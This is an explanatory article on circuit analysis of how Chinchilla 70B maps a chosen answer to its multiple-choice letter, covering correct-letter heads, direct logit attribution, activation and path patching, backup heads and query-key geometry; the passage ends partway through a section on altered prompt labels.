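# Correct-letter heads: how language models pick the answer letter in multiple-choice questions

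## How a transformer answers a multiple-choice question with a letter

Correct-letter heads are components of large language models that help turn a chosen answer into its letter. At the end of a multiple-choice prompt, where the model has to answer A, B, C or D, these heads attend to the letter in front of the correct option and raise that letter's score in the output. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) described them in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and later studies looked for similar heads in other models. This work is circuit analysis, which looks for the components behind one behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

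Multiple-choice tests are popular for evaluating language models because they are easy to mark. A grader compares a single letter with the answer key and never has to judge free text. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known benchmarks, has roughly 16,000 such questions, on topics from high school biology to professional accounting. But what a letter stands for depends on the list of options above it, so the model has to work out which letter goes with which answer for each question.

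### Knowing the answer and naming its label

Take this prompt:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Jupiter
Answer: (
```

A language model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The prompt ends with an opening bracket so that the likely next token is a bare letter. Lieberum and colleagues end their prompts the same way, because otherwise the model may spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens. The bracket is the final position in the prompt, and anything the model has computed about the question must reach that position to affect the answer.

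Each option has a label (A, B, C or D) and a content (the name of a planet). To answer B, a model must identify Mercury as the planet closest to the Sun and link "Mercury" to the label B. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the second ability "multiple choice symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, and later authors shorten the term to "symbol binding". They contrast prompting with labelled options with the older cloze method, in which the researcher scores each candidate answer separately as a continuation of the question. Under the cloze method, the model would receive "Venus" and "Mercury" in separate runs, without letters, so it would not need symbol binding.

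Reordering the options is a simple way to test whether a model's answer follows the option or stays with the letter. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and its most probable answer was A, for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, its most probable answer was still A, which now stood for French beans.

To measure this, they present a question with its options in every possible order and find the content that the model chooses most often. The score, which they call the proportion of plurality agreement, is the share of orders in which the model chooses that content. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model that always answers A would choose each planet in 6 of them and score 25%. Because the score measures only consistency, a model that chose Venus in all 24 orders would score 100% despite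 being wrong every time.

Ordinary accuracy mixes the two abilities. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points out that a wrong letter may come from misunderstanding the question, the format, or both. One way to reduce this ambiguity is to state the answer in the prompt. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours, so the model mostly has to find the right label.

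### The residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which read the vector and add their outputs to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one component adds stays available to later components unless one of them removes it.

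An MLP works on each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information from one position to another. In the planet question, they have to carry information about "Mercury" and "B" to the final bracket, which comes several tokens later and by itself contains nothing about either.

### Inside one attention head

Consider a single head at the final position, and write x(j) for the residual stream at position j as it stands when the head reads it. The head has four matrices, which training has fixed: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Leaving out a normalisation step, its computation is as follows, with t for the final position and d for the length of the query and key vectors:

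```
query:           q    = W_Q x(t)
key:             k(j) = W_K x(j)
score:           s(j) = q · k(j) / √d
attention:       a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(m)),  summed over all m ≤ t
value:           v(j) = W_V x(j)
output:          h    = W_O Σ a(j) v(j),          summed over all j ≤ t
```

The query represents the kind of information relevant to the final position, and each key represents the kind of information available at an earlier position. The dot product of the query and a key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is large when they point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, and W_O maps the average back into the residual stream at the final position.

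Softmax can concentrate most of the attention on one position. Suppose the scores at the labels A, B, C and D are 1, 4, 1 and 0, and the scores at all other positions are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to about 61. The label B therefore receives about 0.89 of the attention, A and C about 0.04 each, and D about 0.02. The head's output at the final position is then mostly the value vector from the label B, transformed by W_O.

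A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values and output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, and the definition of a correct-letter head depends on both. A head that attends strongly to the label B but writes something unrelated to the letter B does not qualify.

A head's output is also a sum over positions, so a researcher can compute each earlier token's contribution, a(j) W_O v(j), and check whether the part of the output that favours B came from the label B. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from the same decomposition.

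### The causal mask

The sums above run only over positions up to t because of the causal mask, which applies at every position and in every layer. It lets a head draw only on its own position and earlier ones. In a multiple-choice question, each label comes before its own content, so a head at the label's position cannot draw on that content.

At the label B, the model has processed the question and "(A) Venus" but not "Mercury". Extra layers do not help, since the same causal mask applies to every head in every layer. Replacing "Mercury" with "Saturn" would not change any activation at the label B. The line break after the option comes after both the label and the content, so its residual stream can hold the letter B, the word "Mercury" and information about whether Mercury answers the question.

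| Position | Option contents already processed | Can it carry information about Mercury? |
|---|---|---|
| Label B | Venus | No |
| Line break after option B | Venus, Mercury | Yes |
| Label C | Venus, Mercury | Yes |
| Label D | Venus, Mercury, Mars | Yes |
| Final position | All four | Yes |

The label B therefore cannot carry a mark meaning "the content here is correct", so a head that attends to B cannot be responding to one. The most direct alternative is that the query selects the label. By the final position, the model may already represent the answer as, say, the second item in the list, and a label's key can encode that it is the second label.

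The head can also find the correct letter another way, because later labels can hold information about earlier options. Lieberum and colleagues sketch an algorithm in which a label gets no attention if the correct option came before it. Otherwise, its score rises with the number of wrong options before it. In the planet question, A has no options before it and scores 0, while B follows one wrong option, Venus, and scores 1. C and D get no attention because Mercury, the correct option, came before them. The head therefore selects B, and its query doesn't need to specify which option is correct.

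Wong and colleagues also point out that a "winner so far" signal can only appear after the winning option, so the first label can never hold one. By the time the model reaches the last label, D, it has processed the contents of the other three options, and if none of them fits, D must be right by elimination. An attention pattern that ends on the correct label is therefore consistent with more than one explanation of how the model chose it.

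### Direct effect and net effect

To find the heads that matter, researchers need a way to measure what each one contributes. The additive residual stream offers a cheap one. At the final position the model divides the stream by its root mean square (RMS, a measure of its overall size) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, each logit is a sum of component contributions, provided that one holds the RMS fixed. For a component with output f at the final position:

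```
direct effect = W_U f / RMS
```

This gives one number per token. The number for B is what the component adds directly to the logit of B, excluding any effect through later components. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this method direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It takes only one run of the model to get these numbers for every head and MLP.

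The raw number is hard to interpret on its own, because logits have no absolute scale. Add the same constant to all of them and softmax returns the same probabilities. A component that raises B by 1.4 has done nothing to favour B over A if it raises A by 1.4 as well. Lieberum and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the four letters:

```
net effect on B = effect on B − mean of the effects on A, B, C and D
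```

Suppose a head contributes 0.2 to A, 1.4 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.3 to D (these figures are also invented). The mean is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5, so the net effect on B is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The net effects on A, C and D are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. If the head added 3 more to every letter, the mean would be 3.5 and the net effect on B would still be 0.9.

Subtracting the mean over the four letters gives a net effect of zero to any component that raises the scores of all four equally, though such a component may be what makes the model answer with a letter rather than a word such as "the". Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would count these components, but it would also credit components that only lower the scores of tokens other than the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues chose the four-letter mean because they wanted to know how the model picks among the options, and they note that a full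 investigation would need both measures.

The four net effects always add up to zero. A head that favoured B by 0.9 on every question would have a large positive effect on the correct letter in the planet prompt. But over questions whose answers fall equally often on A, B, C and D, its average net effect on the correct letter would be (−0.3 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 4, or zero. Only a component whose output changes with the answer can have a high average over such questions.

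### Total effect and activation patching

A head also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs, which receive its output through the residual stream. A component's total effect includes these downstream changes. Researchers measure it with activation patching, in which they replace a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt, then run the rest of the model. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output).

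For the planet question, a suitable second prompt exchanges Mercury and Jupiter:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Jupiter
(C) Mars
(D) Mercury
Answer: (
```

The correct letter is now D. To test one head, the experimenter proceeds as follows.

1. Run the reordered prompt and save the head's output at the final position.
2. Run the original prompt and record the logits of the four letters.
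3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output at the final position with the saved one. All later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.

Suppose the second run gives logits of 2, 6, 2 and 2 for A to D. Their mean is 3, so D is at −1 relative to the mean. If the third run gives 2, 5, 2 and 3, the mean is still 3 and D is at 0, so the head's total effect on D is +1. The model answers B in both runs, so a measure that counted only changed answers would miss this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous measures for exploratory work because usually many components contribute to the output and no single one determines it.

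They also distinguish two uses of the technique. In denoising, the experimenter inserts an activation from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it and checks whether the behaviour appears, which tests whether the activation is sufficient. Noising does the reverse, inserting an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, to test whether the original activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the model needs two heads together, restoring one may have no effect, although breaking either does damage. If either head is enough alone, breaking one may also have no visible effect. With the two planet prompts, the same patch can test both, because a rise in D is evidence about sufficiency for the new answer and a fall in B is evidence about necessity for the old one.

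A patch can reveal only the effects of differences between the prompts. These two prompts share the question, the labels and the four planets, so patching does not detect components that deal with any of those. Mercury moves from second to fourth in the list, which also changes its letter from B to D, so we cannot use this pair to distinguish a component that encodes "D" from one that encodes "fourth".

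### Why the two effects can disagree

A head may have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. For example, it could write a signal to the final position that W_U does not map to any letter, but that a later head uses in its query to find the correct label. Patching the earlier head would then change where the later head attends.

The opposite can also happen. Later components may dampen a logit that has grown too strong. Lieberum and colleagues raise this kind of confidence calibration as a hypothesis. Other heads may also compensate when a patch disrupts the original head. Heimersheim and Nanda call these backup heads and cite work in which the compensation was about 0.7 of the original boost, so a head that added 1.0 would appear to add 0.3. This case is more troubling because the compensation is a reaction to the experiment and may not occur when the model runs normally.

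Some disagreement between direct effects and patching comes from how they are measured. A direct effect is measured on one prompt, whereas patching measures a change between two. A head that pushes equally towards B on both planet prompts has a direct effect on each, but swapping its output between them changes nothing. The direct-effect formula also treats the RMS as fixed, though replacing an activation shifts it slightly, and a patched run combines activations from two prompts in a way the model would never produce by itself.

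Path patching, a more selective intervention, can narrow down the cause. The experimenter replaces an earlier head's activation but lets the change reach only one destination, such as a later head's query or the output logits, and keeps every other component's input as it was. If the letter logits shift when the change reaches only the later head's query, the earlier head affects them through that query.

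## Chinchilla 70B: finding the heads that output the correct letter

Before Lieberum and colleagues' study, circuit analysis had mostly dealt with small language models. Elhage and colleagues had studied transformers with two layers and no MLPs, and another group had traced how a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. It was unclear whether the usual methods would work on a model that large.

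### A task that the smaller models fail

The researchers looked for a behaviour that follows a simple procedure but appears only in a large model. To see whether multiple-choice answering qualified, they tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, using prompts that included five solved examples. They scored each model both by the letter it gave and by the probability it assigned to the text of the correct option.

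| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

With four options, guessing gives 25%. The 7B model scores close to that when it answers with a letter and somewhat better when scored on the text. Lieberum and colleagues take this to mean that it has some of the relevant knowledge but cannot turn it into a letter. But a score of 32% is weak evidence of knowledge, and their other test is cleaner because it requires no knowledge.

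In that test, each question names a token and asks which option matches it. For example, one question asks about "concent" and offers "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Only the 70B model beats chance. The smaller models have a loss (the average negative log probability of the correct letter) of ln 4, or about 1.39, which is what a model would get by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%. So they can tell from the prompt that the answer is A, B, C or D, but not which one.

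More recent small models can also do this task, so this is not a general size threshold. Wong and colleagues studied a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 8 billion, and could read the correct letter from the models' internal states near the end of the prompt, even after shuffling the letters among the options. The Chinchilla researchers suspect that the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and that the task is not inherently hard to learn.

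### From 5,200 components to 45

To study the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues used only the 70B model and six MMLU topics on which it did particularly well, assuming that the circuit would be easier to find there. They removed the solved examples from the prompts. They ran 128 randomly chosen prompts, computed every component's net direct effect on the correct letter at the final position, and averaged the results.

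A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, though they were less than 1% of all components.

The total behind the 80% figure leaves out components that consistently push against the correct letter. If the positive effects added up to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the top 45 components would contribute 8, while the model's overall preference for the correct letter would be only 6. The 80% therefore measures how concentrated the support for the correct letter is, not the share of the final answer that these components explain.

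Most of the 13 MLPs contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, but do little or even some harm when the answer is another letter. An average over all prompts hides this. The researchers treated each MLP as one unit and left the question of which neurons produce its effect for later.

A high direct effect shows that a component's output favours the correct letter on an ordinary run. To test whether the 45 components can determine the answer, Lieberum and colleagues patched them all at once. They ran the model on one question but replaced these components' outputs with their outputs from a second, unrelated question. If the components determine the answer, the model should give the second question's correct letter.

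Lieberum and colleagues compared the result with two reference points. The upper one was the model's ordinary performance on the second question. For the lower one, they ran the model on one question and scored it against the answer to the other, so it could be right only by luck. Patching the 45 components recovered most of the loss and accuracy.

This is good evidence that the 45 components together are nearly sufficient to set the letter. It doesn't show how much the other 5,155 matter, because the patch inserts the 45 components' finished outputs and so bypasses whatever produced them. The researchers describe the set found by such a test as a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that it separates the earlier part from the later part. Some of the recovery may also depend on later components outside the set, since a patch measures total effects.

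They report largely the same components on the word-matching questions but do not show those results. If so, the circuit does not depend on the subject matter of MMLU.

### Four kinds of head

Lieberum and colleagues next examined where the 32 heads attend. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a head may put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero and so take almost nothing from it. They therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token of the prompt and 0.2 to the label B, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The products are 0.08 and 0.4, so the head draws mainly on B even though it attends mostly to the first token.

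They compared these value-weighted patterns across questions with different correct letters and sorted the heads into four groups.

- **Correct-letter heads** attend from the final position to the label of the correct option. One of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), has the largest direct effect of any head in the model.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single-letter heads** attend mostly to one fixed label, such as B, and most of them seem to do so whichever option is correct.
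- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. The researchers think that they strengthen information that has already reached the end of the prompt, but this is a guess from the heads' attention patterns and their place late in the network.

The boundaries are not sharp, and a few heads fit none of the groups. One of these, L30 H45, may use something like the counting algorithm described earlier, in which a label's key reflects how many wrong options came before it.

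The single-letter heads are puzzling because the effect of a head that favoured B on every question would average out to zero if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, so the head would not have made the list. Either the correct letters were unevenly spread over the 128 prompts, or the output of these heads changes with the answer more than their attention patterns suggest.

There are hints of such a change. Nanda, a co-author, pointed out in a forum post a head that attends to B if B is correct. Lieberum later commented that he had suspected some letter-specialised heads of being "proto-correct-letter-heads", but that the team never investigated this. Several such heads, each covering one letter, could together do what a correct-letter head does. The paper also allows for this possibility, but notes that most single-letter heads could not solve the task alone.

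### What attention to the labels rules out

One might have expected a different circuit before seeing the attention patterns. Transformers often contain induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by relying on an earlier head that has copied information about each token onto the token after it. A model could answer multiple-choice questions in a similar way. In the planet question, an early head would copy the letter B forward onto "Mercury". A later head would attend from the final position to "Mercury", because that is the right answer, and pick up the B stored there. The causal mask allows this because the label comes before the content.

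If Chinchilla worked this way, the heads that write the letter would attend to the contents of the options. But of the 32 heads, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 draw noticeably on positions other than the labels and the end of the prompt. Because of the causal mask, a head cannot check at the label B whether Mercury is correct. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the model has probably already determined the answer, and that the correct-letter heads attend to the label only to retrieve its letter. They add that a head could still find the correct option from the labels' keys, as in the counting algorithm.

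The argument depends on where Chinchilla's heads attend, so it does not apply to every model. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They collected questions that a model answered correctly until a persuasive passage changed its answer, then restored one head's original output at a time to see which heads brought the correct answer back. The few heads that mattered most attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option and copy the option's identity from there. This is close to the mechanism that Lieberum and colleagues ruled out for Chinchilla, which suggests that different models solve the same problem in different ways.

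### Tracing the circuit backwards

If the query of a correct-letter head picks out the label, some earlier component must have brought information about the answer to the final position. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find such components. They took one component's output at the final position of another question, patched it into the attention input of one correct-letter head, and measured how much of that head's attention moved to the letter that was correct in the other question.

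Six heads had the strongest effects. L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's content, and the researchers named them content gatherers. These heads sometimes divide their attention between the ends of several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and so resemble the amplification heads. They may clean up or strengthen the content gatherers' output, but this is speculation.

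L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect. It had already stood out when the researchers patched the 45 components one at a time, because its total effect was very large but its direct effect was small. The path patching results explain this difference by showing that the head matters mainly because it changes where the correct-letter heads attend.

In the planet question, L24 H18 would attend to the end of "Mercury", where it could pick up the letter B, the fact that this is the second option, or something about Mercury itself. Path patching shows that the head's output changes the later queries, but it cannot tell us which of these causes the change.

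It is also unclear how the content gatherers find the correct option. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that these heads' query may be a compressed version of the question, which the heads match against a summary of each option stored in its last token, but they call this mere speculation. Sun and colleagues also note that the Chinchilla study identifies the content gatherers and shows that they feed the correct-letter heads' queries, but does not work out what they compute.

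Their own analysis offers a possible answer for other models. The heads they studied also attend to the ends of options, and a single direction in the activations there largely determines which option gets the attention. Changing the activation along that direction changes the model's choice. In one test on Llama-3 8B, restoring only the way the main head, L17 H24, had divided its attention among the options before persuasion recovered about 62% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. These heads are only partly comparable to Chinchilla's content gatherers, because they copy the option's identity themselves, while content gatherers work mainly through the queries of other heads.

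### How the label comes to carry its letter

A correct-letter head that attends to B can raise the logit of B only if the residual stream there contains information the head can use. To measure this, Lieberum and colleagues calculated what each correct-letter head would write if it attended only to one label, using the residual stream from different depths of the network. The effect on the matching letter grew steadily with depth, so the letter's identity becomes easier for these heads to use in later layers.

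They then split the effect into the contributions of individual components at the label positions. Nearly all of it came from MLPs, mostly those after layer 15, though the first attention layer may also contribute. Many MLPs contribute, and different correct-letter heads rely on different ones. The MLPs' contributions are the same whichever option is correct.

The researchers call these components "symbol binding MLPs". These MLPs make the letter itself available for copying. The name is confusing because an MLP at the label B cannot link the letter to "Mercury", which comes later. That link has to come from the attention of the correct-letter heads.

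Lieberum and colleagues combined these findings in a circuit diagram, with dashed lines for unproven connections. The evidence for each link varies a good deal:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An option's content is summarised in its last token | None | Open question |
| Content gatherers match the question to the right content | None | Speculation |
| Content gatherers shape the queries of correct-letter heads | Path patching moves attention to another label | Tested, though the researchers call the analysis preliminary |
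| MLPs supply the letter's identity at each label | Calculation of what the heads would write from each label | Measured on ordinary runs |
| The same MLPs also form the labels' keys | None | Open question |
| Correct-letter heads raise the correct letter's logit | Direct effects, and patching of all 45 components together | Tested as part of the larger set |
| Amplification heads strengthen the result | Attention patterns and position in the network | Conjecture |

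The best-supported part of the circuit therefore runs from the content gatherers through the correct-letter heads to the output. It does not cover how the model decides that Mercury is the right answer. The researchers deliberately set aside knowledge retrieval and studied how the model turns an answer into a letter.

### Total effects that do not fit

Patching the 45 components one at a time gave less tidy results than patching them together. The total effects were only loosely related to the direct effects. L24 H18's strong total effect makes sense because it works through later heads. But the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation for this.

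Across 1,024 prompts separated by correct letter, each component's total effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a considerable effect on some prompts. Strangely, when B was correct, almost all components had a negative total effect, meaning that inserting a component's output from a question with the answer B tended to lower B's score relative to the other letters.

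Later components can cancel a component's direct effect, so the researchers considered keeping only components whose total effect was also high. They decided against it because the total effects were so erratic. Their list of 45 may therefore include some components that make little difference to the final answer.

The result for B is also hard to reconcile with the joint patch. The researchers tested the joint patch separately for each correct letter. They report that it recovers most of the performance and mention no exception for B. If the effects of single components added up, 45 mostly negative effects could not produce a recovery. The components must interact, so inserting one output among 44 that point to another letter has a different effect from inserting all 45 at once.

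Lieberum and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for the mismatch between direct and total effects: confidence calibration in later layers, backup behaviour, side effects of mixing activations from two prompts, and the fixed RMS in the direct-effect formula. They did not test any of them on the circuit.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes calibration and backup more plausible. It studied a 7B version of Chinchilla as it completed factual statements. The researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the effect on the most likely next token. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, as with the two strongest components in the 70B model.

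Later layers in the 7B model compensated in two ways when an attention layer's output was replaced. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 led layer 20 to increase its contribution, which made up part of the loss. Some later MLPs also normally lowered the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer supported that token. The increase in layer 20 fits the backup explanation, and the MLPs behave as calibration would require. But the 7B model cannot answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and the experiments replaced whole layers, so they show only that such compensation occurs in a closely related model.

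The fixed RMS is a weaker candidate. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching one component usually changes the final RMS very little. The change can matter more in a small model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can compensate for the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero could even increase the model's preference for the correct token when the head's direct effect was positive. Normalisation can therefore reverse the sign of an effect, but one head in Pythia-160M probably makes up far more of the residual stream than one of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads.

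None of these explanations accounts well for the negative effects when B is correct. If later components act as a backup and offset part of a change, the measured effect keeps the same sign. To make the effect negative, they would have to offset more than the whole change, and do so mainly when B is correct. The researchers suspect that backup behaviour distorts these results, but they do not explain why B differs from the other letters.

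If Chinchilla has backup heads, the search may also have missed some of them, because Lieberum and colleagues ranked components by their direct effects in the intact model, where a backup may contribute very little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this problem on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads for the indirect-object task. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely separated the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 where chance is 0.50 and a perfect ranking is 1. The score rose to 0.94 after the three primary heads were removed.

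Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also question whether backups react to the experiment at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value when the statement has the opposite truth value, and measured how other units responded.

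Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and their contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Most of them, 52, were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, units that oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. This weaker opposition looks like a repair if someone simply removes the signal. The researchers selected the units because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so we cannot tell from these numbers how common counterweights are in general.

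If Chinchilla has similar counterweights, then backup and calibration may be largely the same process. The small total effects of its two strongest components would then reflect how the model normally works, and their direct effects would overstate their importance. Lieberum and colleagues replaced each component's output completely, which cannot show whether another unit switched on in response or was already counteracting that output. Replacing the output in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could distinguish the two cases.

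## Chinchilla 70B: what the queries and keys encode, and what changes with the labels

The content gatherers change the queries of the correct-letter heads, but path patching could not show what those queries encode. In the planet question, a query that selects the label B could represent the second item in the list, the letter B, or a mixture of the two. If the labels were O, E, B and P instead, a query for the second item would select E, while a query for the letter B would select the third option. To find out what the queries encode, Lieberum and colleagues decomposed the dot product of query and key, then changed the labels and layout of the prompts.

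### The four parts of a query-key match

For each correct-letter head, the researchers ran 1,024 MMLU prompts and saved the query at the final position and the keys at the four labels. They split each vector into an average over the whole dataset and a remainder:

```
q = q_mean + q_diff
k = k_mean + k_diff

q · k =  q_mean · k_mean
       + q_diff · k_mean
       + q_mean · k_diff
       + q_diff · k_diff
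```

Here q_diff is the difference between one prompt's query and the average query, and k_diff is the difference between one label's key and the average label key. The four products do different jobs:

| Term | Can it differ between the four labels? | Can it identify the correct one? |
|---|---|---|
| q_mean · k_mean | No | No |
| q_diff · k_mean | No | No |
| q_mean · k_diff | Yes | Only if the keys change with the answer |
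| q_diff · k_diff | Yes | Yes, even if the keys stay the same |

The first two terms add the same amount to the scores of all four labels, so they don't change how attention is divided among them. They can still affect how much attention the labels receive compared with the rest of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that q_mean has this role. The heads attend almost only to labels, so the average query may match a feature that all labels share and other tokens lack.

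The third term can test whether the heads use the counting algorithm, in which the labels' keys alone identify the answer. If they did, this term would be highest at whichever letter is correct.

The researchers averaged each term over 256 prompts for each correct letter. In all the correct-letter heads, only the fourth term identified the correct label. These heads therefore don't find the answer by matching a fixed query against the keys. Either the average query has no component that matches a "correct label" feature, or the keys have no such feature, or both.

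L30 H45 may use the counting algorithm, but this result does not show whether it does, because the analysis covers only the correct-letter heads. Some heads outside the main groups may well read information about the answer from the keys. One of them attends to the label after the correct one, which is the first label that can hold information about the correct option.

### Why three dimensions are enough

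To find the directions in q_diff and k_diff that matter for choosing a label, the researchers applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to each head's centred queries and keys together. SVD finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three components accounted for about 65–80% of the variance, and each further component added much less.

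The researchers then kept only these three components and checked whether the heads still worked. The heads' direct effects hardly changed. To measure the total effect, they took the label keys and the final query from a second prompt, reduced them to three components, and computed the resulting attention. They patched this attention into the first prompt only at the final position, because the three components might not describe what the heads do elsewhere. The result was the same as with the full queries and keys.

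The reduced patch works as well as the full one, so the 20–35% of the variance outside the three components seems to make no difference to the choice among A, B, C and D. Neither patch works as well as patching all 45 components did, because here only the correct-letter heads receive anything from the second prompt.

Three dimensions sounds like a striking result for a head in a 70-billion-parameter model, but much of it follows from there being four labels. Every prompt contains one A, one B, one C and one D. The averages of k_diff for the four labels therefore add up to zero, and any three of them determine the fourth:

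```
mean(A) + mean(B) + mean(C) + mean(D) = 0
mean(D) = −(mean(A) + mean(B) + mean(C))
```

Four such averages can never span more than three dimensions, so keys would pass this test whether they encoded the letter or the place in the list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, derives the same limit for lists of facts. If a model has one vector for each place in a list of n facts, the differences between these vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions.

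A low rank is more informative when the list is longer. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B with lists of nine items. Nine centred averages can span up to eight dimensions, but the part of the queries and keys that encoded order usually took up only two or three, so these heads compressed the order information. Four labels allow at most three dimensions, so Chinchilla's three cannot show whether its heads use a similarly compact code.

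The number of dimensions rules out a code that places the letters on a single scale of how far down the list they are, at least if the heads' scores come from a plain dot product. Suppose the keys lay on a line, with A at −3, B at −1, C at 1 and D at 3. Multiplying these numbers by any query would give the highest score to A or D, so the head could never select B or C.

### Queries that point at their keys

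In a plot of the three components for L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries lay in the same space, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the cluster of keys from that answer's label.

The substantive finding is that each query points toward the key it selects. The attention patterns already implied that queries and keys match somehow, but taking four averages does not guarantee this alignment. The plot suggests that the final position and the labels use the same code, and that the head compares the two directly.

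The queries cluster much less cleanly than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a label's key is the same whichever option is correct, and that the spread of the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. If so, a question that is hard for the model would produce a query between two corners, and the head would split its attention between two labels.

The letters' average vectors form only a rough tetrahedron, because in every correct-letter head at least two of them overlap considerably. A single head may therefore be poor at telling those letters apart, which could be one reason the model has several such heads.

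A small example with invented numbers shows how the match works. Place the four keys at the corners of a tetrahedron and let the query point at C:

```
key A = ( 1,  1,  1)
key B = ( 1, −1, −1)
key C = (−1,  1, −1)
key D = (−1, −1,  1)

query = (−2,  2, −2)
```

The keys add up to zero, and every pair is equally far apart. The query is twice the key for C. Its dot product with C's key is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and its dot product with each of the other keys is −2. If we leave out the scaling by √d and the other three terms, softmax gives C about 0.999 of the attention. A query pointing at another corner would select that label just as clearly.

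In prompts labelled A to D, C is always the third item, so this example doesn't show whether the corner for C means "the letter C" or "the third item". The researchers had to change the prompts to tell the two apart.

### Changing the prompts

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If the dimensions encoded only that, the heads should work equally well with any labels. To test this, they kept the three components they had found with A, B, C and D and repeated the patching test on altered prompts.

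| Change to the prompt | Result with the three components |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks between the options | No significant difference |
| No opening sentence about an intelligent AI answering questions on the topic | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| Random capital letters in alphabetical order, such as M, N, O, P | Plotted in an appendix, without a separate conclusion |
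| The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The model itself does badly, and the heads contribute almost nothing |

The first two changes remove the line breaks and the opening sentence but keep the labels. The three dimensions still encode the same information, so the heads do not depend on the exact layout of the prompt.

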